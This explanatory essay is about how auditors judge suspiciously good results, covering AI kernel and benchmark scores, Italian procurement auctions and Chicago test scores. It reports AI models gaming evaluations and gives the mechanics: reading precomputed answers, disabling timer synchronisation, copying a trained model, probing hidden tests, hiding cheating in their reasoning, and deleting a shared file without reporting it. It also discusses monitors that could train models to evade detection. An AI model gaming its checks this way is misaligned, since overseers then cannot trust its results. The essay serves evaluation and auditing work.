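A planner can usually offer some explanation for a gain. The explanation is useful to an auditor if it predicts something that nobody has checked yet. For example, if the manufacturer's software attributes the saving to fuller trucks, the number of trips should fall by an amount the auditor can calculate. Dispatch records from the first few weeks would show whether it did.

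The explanation for the fast GELU kernel does well on this test. PyTorch runs seven separate steps and uses the chip's main memory for each, while the kernel reads each number once and does all seven steps before writing the result. This should cut data movement to about a seventh. Because memory is the bottleneck in this task, a speed-up of 8.5 times is roughly what an auditor would expect. The kernel should also need less space for intermediate results, and it used about half as much memory as PyTorch.

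Another of the same study's explanations doesn't fit its estimates. In one task, a matrix multiplication is followed by four shorter steps. The researchers estimate that in a 16-bit format the multiplication takes about 0.4 ms and the other steps about 0.15 ms in total. GPT-5.5's kernel combined the shorter steps and was 1.70 times as fast as PyTorch, which the researchers attribute to the time saved on those steps. But even if those steps took no time, the kernel would be only 0.55 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.4, times as fast.

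The kernel may still be sound, since the estimates are approximate. But because of the discrepancy, an auditor can check whether the multiplication also got faster or the estimated times are wrong.

A proof is stronger evidence than a successful prediction. On the task where GPT-5.5 was 235 times as fast as PyTorch, the calculation ends by replacing every positive number with 0, then every negative number. The result is always zeros, so a kernel that writes zeros is correct for every ordinary input. Computers can check much longer proofs than this one.

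A proof doesn't show that its premises are true, though. The manufacturer's software might validly prove that its plan is the cheapest possible at the prices in the freight table, even if one of those prices is wrong.

### How accurate are AI reviewers?

After the stricter tests, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read each kernel's code and decide whether it was an exploit.

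| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both models flagged it | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The researchers then examined the six joint flags and judged that four were exploits and two were legitimate kernels written for one input size. Requiring both models to agree discarded some real faults. The researchers describe the eight flags that only Claude raised as incorrect algebra that happened to give acceptable answers in the tests. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 raised concerned unusual inputs, where what counts as an error is debatable. The audit doesn't show how many exploits both models missed among the other 405.

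One of the four confirmed exploits is debatable. GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that multiplies the numbers in a row one after another and records the running product. When the product reaches zero, the kernel stops and fills the rest of the row with zeros. Claude said the kernel would give wrong answers if the product never reached zero, but in that case the kernel doesn't stop early. GPT-5.5 made the better objection that an infinite or undefined value later in the row would change PyTorch's answer. The kernel is correct for finite numbers, because zero times any finite number is zero.

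The kernel's 4.3-times speed-up is less trustworthy than its output. With the test's random inputs, the product became too small for the chip to represent after about 150 of the 32,768 numbers. On a row of numbers close to 1, the kernel might have to multiply all of them and lose most of its speed advantage. An auditor should therefore check both the kernel's answers and its speed on realistic inputs.

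Shetty and Jain built a similar reviewer, HackDetector, for their GSO benchmark. They give GPT-5 the tests, the human expert's solution, the model's solution and a short set of criteria. They then ask it for several separate verdicts and take the majority. On average, HackDetector classified about 30% of attempts as exploits. Exploits that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts.

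One of the exploits involved a function that had to recognise lists of consecutive row numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped it up by checking only the first, middle and last entries. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the function would return row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used random lists, which almost never match at all three points, but a reviewer can see the problem by reading the code.

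Taking the majority of several verdicts removes some random mistakes. If each verdict is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if GPT-5 makes the same mistake about a piece of code every time, five verdicts are no better than one. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected exploits by hand. This helps reduce false alarms, but it can't show how many exploits the system misses.

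They also found fewer exploits when they required a larger speed-up for success, and concluded that most exploits were too crude to meet a demanding standard. At their usual standard of 95% of the expert's speed-up, exploits made up 1% to 5% of attempts. That percentage is a share of all attempts, so it has to fall as fewer attempts succeed, even if high scores are no more trustworthy. If 10% of all attempts met the standard and 3% of all attempts were exploits that met it, exploits would make up 30% of the successes.

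### A false alarm

METR ran a public challenge in which people wrote a fast kernel and an automated system checked it for cheating. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant describes changing one ordinary setting meant to reduce delays in reading from memory. The kernel gave correct answers, and Claude's written review called it legitimate. The system flagged it as an exploit anyway and kept it off the leaderboard.

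The kernel processed about 423,000 numbers a second, slightly fewer than the participant's starting version (about 430,000). An auditor looking for the source of the gain would have found that there was no gain. The participant reported the problem as a bug but didn't identify its cause, and one case can't show how often such false alarms happen.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

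A language model can use a shortcut and still write plausible reasoning before its answer, so an auditor who reads that reasoning may miss the cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, proposed measuring how much of the reasoning the model needed to earn its reward.

One method cuts off a model's reasoning at several points, makes it answer immediately each time, and records the average reward. Suppose an honest model earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. If reward is plotted against the share of reasoning, the area under the curve is about 0.33. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.95. The method flags a response if its area is larger than the model's average before training, when the researchers assume it wasn't cheating.

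To test this, researchers trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In others, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct, so the models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

To find out which responses were exploits, the researchers changed the loophole so that the disguised answer was wrong. If a model then failed, it had been copying. An auditor who already knows about a loophole could use the same check, but measuring effort is more useful when nobody knows what the loophole is. In one trial, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by effort score and had a language model compare the groups. It correctly identified the leaked problem numbers.

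The researchers compared their effort method with a larger language model that read the reasoning. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of exploits found with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the effort method scored close to 1 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the larger model. In programming it scored about 0.6, against less than 0.1. An F1 of 0.6 could mean that the method finds 60% of exploits and that 40% of its flags are false alarms. This is much better than the larger model's result, but the method is still too unreliable to reject plans automatically.

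In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used only responses that had earned the full reward, so the reward couldn't separate the honest responses from the exploits. Their method worked because the planted loopholes were easier than the problems. A real breakthrough might also be easy once a model has seen the right idea, and would then look like cheating. The method can also flag a model that keeps reasoning after it knows the answer, or one that can guess the answer from a short list. One model stopped writing reasoning when it exploited a loophole, so there was nothing to measure. The researchers expect that a model trained to keep its effort score low would learn to delay the shortcut until the end, but they didn't test this.

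### Reviewers who change their minds

Asking a planner to explain a suspicious result also gives the planner a chance to persuade the auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post, describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases involving purchasing, access permissions and disclosures about AI models. In each case, one AI model made a decision with slightly less evidence than the relevant policy required, and another model audited the decision.

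In one type of case, an AI system met the overall standard for release but performed worse for small businesses. The policy required the company to disclose this weakness or have an approved way to deal with it. The auditor noticed that the evidence was incomplete. The other model admitted this but argued that disclosure and later testing would be enough. In some cases, the auditor then approved the decision with caveats.

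When the audited model couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When it could reply, the auditor changed a correct objection into an approval in 12% of cases, even though the reply contained no new evidence. This fell to 4% when the auditor was reminded that confidence and polished explanations aren't evidence. The result without replies is only suggestive because the sample is small. If the true rate were 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no wrong approvals in 25 cases.

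The post suggests a rule that would have prevented these reversals. If the auditor objects that a requirement lacks evidence, the plan can't pass until the planner supplies that evidence or the auditor explains why the requirement doesn't apply. Under this rule, the manufacturer's auditor could insist on a haulier's quote for the free route, however sensible the planner's account of it sounded. The post acknowledges that the rule may be too strict, because a planner can sometimes answer an objection by explaining facts the auditor already has. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because none of its cases deserved approval.

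### Plans that nobody can test soon

An auditor often has to judge a research proposal years before anyone knows whether it worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

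The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the experts preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and the top score probably overstates that model's ability because it was picked for being the highest. If ten models had guessed independently, the best of them would have scored about 58% on average. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

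The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the models had no discussion stage. One of the study's researchers agreed with this in a reply to comments on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE*, and also that human agreement was above chance only after discussion, and only when the reviewers felt strongly confident. Discussion may have helped because the reviewers were talking to each other and not to the proposal's writer. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers from different discussions, so the improvement wasn't just each pair conforming.

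Even perfect agreement with the experts wouldn't show that a reviewer could recognise successful research. The experts might share a mistaken belief about which methods work, and a model trained to agree with them would learn it too. The test also contains no planted exploits, so it measures general judgement rather than the ability to catch a proposal that merely looks good.

A faster substitute for the real outcome can introduce its own errors. *TastyBench* judges research by how quickly papers gain citations, but says this is probably a flawed measure of quality. Similarly, the manufacturer can compare its freight bills with the forecast after a month, but it may take years to find out how many customers left because of slower deliveries.

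## AI results that looked too good, false and true

People who test AI models have often found out what produced an extreme score. Sometimes the model had cheated by using an exploit, and sometimes it could really do something no earlier model could.

### Reading the highest-scoring runs

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described cheating by several models, mainly OpenAI's o3. On one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program searched the test code's memory for the correct answer, which the test had already calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time.

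METR found cases like this in RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, by picking out unusually high scores and reading what the model had done. Most of these scores did not come from cheating, so METR used the check only to choose which runs people should read. In three groups of tasks where the check found cheating, METR then read every run and found far more cheating. Many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not earned a high score.

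The method did not work on HCAST, a set of software tasks where no score can exceed 1 and many runs either pass or fail, because an honest success and a successful exploit both score 1. METR instead had another language model read those runs, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task it cheated every time. METR suggests that this was partly because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder. Human experts who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

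A software engineer later repeated the RE-Bench task on which o3 cheated most. The model had to speed up a program that trains a language model, without noticeably changing the trained result. It could cheat by copying a finished model already on the machine instead of doing the training. o3 cheated in all ten runs, and still did when told not to copy the finished model. When the engineer also warned that cheating would mean disqualification, it cheated in three runs out of ten. Another language model judged the runs, and the engineer had tested it on only a few examples, so the exact counts are less certain than the general result.

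Other testers have found exploits that raised scores without making them look extreme. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre tests models for the government, collected several cases in late 2025. The company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. A real improvement in a new model might easily produce a 15% gain, so an auditor who checked only very high scores would have missed the exploit. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, some models found information about later versions of the code in the project's history.

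NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, even if the model misunderstood the task or broke no written rule. This definition suits an auditor who wants to know whether U is a good guide to V. Such solutions also make models that did the work properly look worse by comparison.

### One model, three results

METR also measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR runs a model about six times on each task, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

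In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Some of its submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
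| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A small change in the success rate on long tasks can have this effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. METR uses a kind of curve in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. For this model, the curve would cross 50% at 8.5 hours. If the model had cheated on another quarter of the 16-hour runs and the tester counted them as successes, the 16-hour rate would be 65% and the curve would cross 50% at about 150 hours. Most of that increase comes from extending a nearly flat line beyond the longest tasks in the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take an expert 16 hours or more.

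METR didn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

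An earlier case was harder to spot from the score. METR added GPT-5.4 to its results in April 2026. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports secondhand that the model's time horizon was 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The article also gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured in February. A result of 270 hours would have made any auditor suspicious, but 13 hours would have looked like a slight improvement on a rival, even though exploits accounted for more than half of it.

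### How often models cheat

An auditor should be more suspicious of a high score when the model cheats more often. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the rates for the other models, including 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

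These rates can be combined with the scores, as in the earlier formula for exploits and breakthroughs. Suppose that an honest run on some task has a 1% chance of an extreme score, that a run with cheating has a 20% chance, and that a model cheats in a share p of its runs. The chance that an extreme score came from cheating is then

0.20p ÷ (0.20p + 0.01(1 − p))

For GPT-6.2 Astra, p is 0.008, so it would cheat in 80 of 10,000 runs. Those 80 runs would produce 16 extreme scores and the 9,920 honest runs would produce about 99, so about 14% of its extreme scores would come from cheating. In the same number of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash would get 1,256 extreme scores from cheating and only about 37 from honest work.

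| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance that an extreme score came from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% |

An auditor would be right to guess that Astra's extreme score was genuine and that Flash's was not. Both scores would still be worth reviewing, because under the figures used earlier, a review is worthwhile if the chance of an exploit is above 5%.

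The models also differ in ability, which the table doesn't account for. If 5% of Astra's honest runs reached the extreme score instead of 1%, the chance that such a score came from cheating would fall from 14% to 3%. If only 0.1% of Flash's honest runs reached it, the chance would rise from 97% to 99.7%. A model's record of honest successes on similar tasks can therefore matter as much as its record of cheating.

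The 20% in the calculation is a guess, because Gray Swan measures how often models cheat, not how high they score when they do. Some of the cheating it counts would not produce a remarkable score. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a model that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

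Cheating rates also vary from test to test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest rate; the next-best model cheated 39% of the time and Grok 78%. With 11% in the formula instead of 4.1%, the chance that an extreme score from Opus 5.5 came from cheating rises from 46% to 71%.

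In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), five leading models tried to cheat at much more similar rates. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. According to The Decoder, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, which stood out in METR's tests, had the second-highest rate, at 12.6%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

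An auditor would ideally have a rate for the same model on the same kind of task. The rates for o3 on METR's two sets of tasks differed by more than a factor of 43, over half the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's results. A rate from a general test is better than nothing, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for a particular job.

### Extreme results that were real

FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

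Someone who knew only the 2025 result would have found a score nearly 20 times as high very hard to believe, but the results in between made it much less surprising. Earlier AI models had between them solved all but one of the problems in the tier, and GPT-6 Astra solved that one too.

Paid freelance work shows a similar jump, from a lower starting point. According to IT Brew, the best AI models could complete about a fifth of a set of real freelance jobs to an acceptable standard by October 2026, up from 2.5% for the best model a year earlier. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, whose team runs the test, said the progress is obvious to anyone who looks at the finished work. It was also on this test that his team first noticed models taking shortcuts, such as using an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model. An auditor would have been wrong to dismiss the eightfold improvement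 as cheating, but would still have needed to check for fakes.

The most surprising result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on November 20, 2026. People had been announcing false proofs of the conjecture for more than a century, so judging by that record, a new one was almost certain to be wrong.

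The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes separate computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which confirmed both the proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25.

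A good check can overcome even a very bad record. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 announced proofs of famous conjectures are wrong, and that a computer check passes a wrong proof once in a million times and a correct one every time. A proof that passes then has odds of

(1 ÷ 999) × (1 ÷ 0.000001) ≈ 1,000 to 1

in favour of being correct. The check can be this reliable because it doesn't depend on how the proof was found, who found it or how convincing it sounds. People still have to read the statement at the top, to make sure that it is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. But that takes a few definitions, and nobody has to read 17 million lines.

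OpenAI's mathematics results from the previous month were more mixed. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Judged by past records, 722 research papers from one model in one day would have looked absurd, but almost all of them had not been withdrawn a day later.

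The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI*. A correct proof remains correct however many other attempts failed, whereas in an A/B test that many attempts would be a reason to distrust the successes. But the number of attempts does matter when readers judge a proof by how convincing it looks. If a model wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of 4,000 problems, it would produce 40 false proofs. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. The remaining 400 or so needed some other kind of review.

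### Past records go out of date

All these real results would have failed a comparison with past performance, which was the easiest way to judge the supply-chain manufacturer's 60% plan. The manufacturer's past savings of 3% to 8% remain a useful guide because warehouses and trucks change slowly, but records of what AI models can do go out of date much sooner.

In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called this on-trend. If an auditor had then decided to flag any result more than four times as long (above 10.8 hours), Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would have triggered the flag three months later. So would Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 and which The Decoder puts at 16 hours or more. By June, even METR's most cautious figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was above the cut-off. A flag that every leading model triggers doesn't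 help an auditor decide which ones to examine.

If ability doubles every d months and the auditor's records are m months old, a typical honest result today is about 2^(m/d) times as good as the records. With a doubling time of four months and records a year old, it is eight times as good. A cut-off that flags anything more than five times as good as the records would flag typical honest results but miss an exploit that made a weak model look five times as good.

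One fix is to compare a result with the trend instead of the last record, as METR did with Sol. A time horizon of 270 hours would have been up to 17 times the one METR had published for Mythos Preview only seven weeks before, far above any trend in the earlier results. But if testers explain away every result above the trend, they will be slow to notice when progress really speeds up. METR avoided relying on the trend alone by also using Sol's scores on other tests, which are unlikely to share a loophole with METR's own.

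Some tests stop being useful because models score near the top of the range the tests can measure. METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 leaves almost no room for improvement. On such tests, an excellent model and a model that has found the answers get nearly the same score, as they did on HCAST.

Physical limits and proof checks stay valid much longer. A chip can move only so much data per second, whoever writes the kernel, and Lean applies the same rules to a proof whether a student or an AI model wrote it. An estimate of a physical limit may need correcting if it rests on a wrong assumption, but better models don't make it out of date.

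### Exploits that nobody caught

These cases can't show what share of extreme scores are false, because they include only exploits that somebody caught. To get a rough idea of how many it was missing, METR used both a check on high scores and a language model to look for cheating in the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases. The check on high scores also found one that the language model missed, and the language model found two that the check missed.

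Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals live in a forest. The check on high scores found three cases and the language model found four, with two in common. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be

3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6

This suggests that both methods missed one case beyond the five they found between them. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. It is also probably too low, because blatant cheating is easy to find with either method and subtle cheating is hard. METR says its counts may be a significant underestimate.

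AISI also treats the cheating rates it reports as minimums. People there read through the runs behind every ability score that AISI publishes, and as far as they know, no successful cheating remains in those scores. Asking the models is not a reliable way to find more cheating, because they didn't always admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

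A low rate of detected cheating can mean that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating well. METR warned in 2025 that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it, training may also reward exploits that the monitor can't detect. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, METR wrote that it might become more worried about future models if they showed much less bad behaviour, in case they had learned to avoid detection. The cheating rates in the table could also be too low because of undetected cheating. If Astra cheated in 5% of runs but testers detected cheating in only 0.8% of runs, the chance that its extreme score came from cheating would be about 51% instead of 14%.

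Nearly all the cases come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof. That makes it easier to expose exploits and confirm real breakthroughs. Where results take years, as with a supply network or safety research, an exploit can go unnoticed for just as long, and people may reject a real breakthrough without ever learning that it would have worked.

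## Suspicion rules in finance, procurement and schools

Public buyers, school authorities and financial regulators also have to deal with results that look too good. In some cases, a trial, a repeat test or the collapse of a fraud later revealed the truth. Those cases show what various rules caught and missed, and what drawbacks they had.

### Reviewing low bids or excluding them

When a city needs a road repaired, it usually invites construction firms to bid and gives the contract to the lowest bidder. A very low bid may come from an efficient firm, from one that plans to demand more money later, or from one that has underestimated its costs. The firm that most underestimates its costs tends to offer the lowest price. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it is closely related to the optimizer's curse.

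Under Article 69 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive, part of its *Rules on Public Contracts*, a buyer must ask a firm to explain a price that appears abnormally low. The firm might point to a cheaper construction method, an original design or unusually good terms from a supplier. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the price. If the price is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law, the buyer must reject the bid. Otherwise, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells explains, the buyer must investigate but need not reject it.

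The article doesn't define "abnormally low". Germany's federal procurement agency asks for an explanation when the lowest price is more than 20% below the next one, according to *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2018). Some buyers, including those in Chile, Japan and Switzerland, have instead used formulas that automatically exclude extreme bids.

Italy has used both review and automatic exclusion for the same kind of work, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment comparing them. Until June 2006, automatic exclusion was compulsory for most public works contracts below about €5 million. Firms bid by offering a discount on the reserve price, the most the buyer would pay. The buyer set aside the highest and lowest 10% of the discounts and averaged the rest, then averaged the remaining discounts that were above that first average. The highest discount below the second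 average won.

*Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) gives an example in which 50 firms offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. The first average is 25.5% and the second is 35.5%. The firm offering 35% wins because its discount is the highest below the second average. The formula rejects 15 larger discounts, and the buyer pays 65% of the reserve price instead of 50%.

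In the other kind of auction, the highest discount wins unless the buyer's engineers judge it unreliable. They start with the best offer and ask the firm to justify it if they have doubts. They rejected the best offer in about 10% of the auctions that Decarolis studied. His data on road contracts in northern Italy show how different the two kinds of auction look:

| | Review of the best offer | Automatic exclusion |
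|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 338 | 892 |
| Average winning discount | 30.7% | 13.8% |
| Average number of bids | 9 | 56 |
| Average gap between the winning discount and the next one down | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |

The buyers who chose review may have differed from the others in ways that affect prices. Turin provides a better comparison. The city replaced automatic exclusion with review in early 2003, after a bid-rigging case became public, and the surrounding county followed two months later. The central government then blocked similar reforms elsewhere. In Decarolis (2013), *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, the changes in Turin are measured against changes in similar places that had to keep the formula:

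| Effect of switching to review | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | up 12 to 14 points | up about 8 points |
| Cost overruns, as a share of the reserve price | up 4 to 7 points | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | up 19 to 39 points | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
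| Time taken to choose a winner | up 24 to 34 days | up 35 to 59 days |

Turin lost between a third and a half of its initial savings to higher overruns, but Decarolis estimates that the final cost of a project still fell by about 8% of the reserve price, or €80,000 to €100,000. Two engineers working on a review for 58 extra days would have cost about €19,000. The effect on discounts held up in further tests, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that review got the city better prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to worse work.

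The county spent longer on its reviews than the city and had smaller overruns, which suggests that careful review helps. But this comparison covers only two administrations, and the county had a tighter budget and more reason to care about its roads. Its discounts also rose less than the city's. Firms that expect a hard review may bid higher so that their price doesn't look suspicious, and the buyer then loses part of a genuine saving.

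Review looks less effective in a later sample of 1,013 road contracts awarded this way. The average reserve price was about €394,000 and the average winning price was €266,000, a discount of 32%. After renegotiation, the average final price was €389,000, only 1% below the reserve price. A buyer can therefore accept a firm's explanation for a low price and still end up paying a high one, though without the same figures for automatic exclusion, we can't tell which method was cheaper in the end.

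The Italian studies can't say how many of the rejected discounts were genuine, because another firm did the work each time.

### How bidders moved the cut-off

Under the formula, a firm that offers a much larger discount than the others is sure to lose, so guessing the other firms' offers is more useful than knowing its own costs. Conley and Decarolis show that if each firm submits one bid, the only equilibrium is for all of them to offer no discount. The formula then picks a winner by lottery at the highest possible price. In practice firms did offer discounts, and in Turin most bids were close to a customary discount of 17% or 18%.

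Firms that control several bids can influence the averages instead of guessing them. In a hypothetical tender for a €300,000 contract, 43 firms offer no discount, while a cartel submits one bid with a 1% discount and six with 2%. The formula sets aside five of the zero bids and five of the 2% bids. The first average is 0.075%, and the second, of the 1% bid and the remaining 2% bid, is 1.5%. The highest discount below 1.5% is the cartel's 1%, so the cartel wins the contract at €297,000. With seven zero bids, it would have had a 14% chance of winning, for an expected contract value of €42,000.

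Turin's bidders called the extra bids "supporting bids". These had no chance of winning and were meant only to shift the average. The court documents identify 95 firms in eight cartels, about 12% of the firms that bid in the 276 auctions in the case. The cartels won 184 of those auctions. Police had recorded their phone calls, and some of the people involved confessed.

The formula set aside the top and bottom 10% of bids to stop extreme bids from distorting the result, but a cartel could submit more extreme bids than the formula removed. This was possible because the formula calculated the cut-off from the bids themselves. A company that discards the top 1% of a planner's proposals would have the same problem if the planner could add worthless high-scoring plans, which would push a slightly lower-scoring exploit below the cut-off.

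The cartels competed with one another, and the average winning discount in the Turin auctions was 17.4%, compared with 13.4% in a wider sample from northern Italy. Conley and Decarolis argue that bid coordination probably saved buyers money compared with the equilibrium in which nobody offers a discount. Independent firms were worse off because they won less often and at lower prices. Automatic exclusion was also bad at finding efficient builders. Decarolis estimates that it fails to choose the lowest bidder two-thirds of the time, and that this raises production costs by about a sixth.

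When some contracts moved from the formula to review, 774 firms left the market. Conley and Decarolis's statistical tests placed 159 of them in coordinating groups, and many of those firms looked like shell companies that existed only to submit extra bids.

Even so, Italy went back to automatic exclusion in 2011, when it lifted a 2008 ban on using the formula for contracts above €1 million. Small towns had complained that they couldn't afford the engineers and lawyers needed to review bids, and Milan feared delays to its preparations for a world fair. The county of Turin, which had been among the first to abandon the formula, also returned to it to save time. Decarolis suggests a central review office that many towns could share.

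### Test scores in Chicago

Chicago schools gave pupils the same standardised test every year, and good results could matter a great deal to teachers and principals. Some raised scores dishonestly, for example by changing pupils' answers after the test. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for this in third- to seventh-grade pupils' answer sheets.

They started with classes whose scores rose unusually fast in one year and then rose little, or fell, in the next. When a teacher inflates a class's scores, the pupils don't keep the extra marks after they move to another teacher. But a class that got lucky shows the same pattern, and so might one that went from an excellent teacher to a poor one.

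They therefore also looked at the answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of correct answers for many pupils, and pupils in that class may get hard questions right after missing easy ones. Levitt told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that they were looking for "outliers in two different dimensions".

An invented example shows how much the second sign can add. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 classes cheated, and that 280 of these had very large gains, including 200 that also had suspicious answers. Suppose also that 5% of the 9,600 honest classes had very large gains and that, independently, 5% had suspicious answers. Then 480 honest classes would have very large gains, but only 24 would have both signs. A class with a very large gain would have a 37% chance of having cheated, and a class with both signs an 89% chance. The second sign would add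 less if honest teaching sometimes produced both, as it might if a teacher drilled a class on a few difficult topics.

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because the method misses careful cheating. For example, a teacher who changed different answers for each pupil would leave no identical blocks of answers.

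Jacob and Levitt were able to check their method in spring 2002, when the school system retested more than 100 classrooms that they had sorted in advance. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating. Classes that had made large gains with normal-looking answers kept those gains, as did classes chosen at random.

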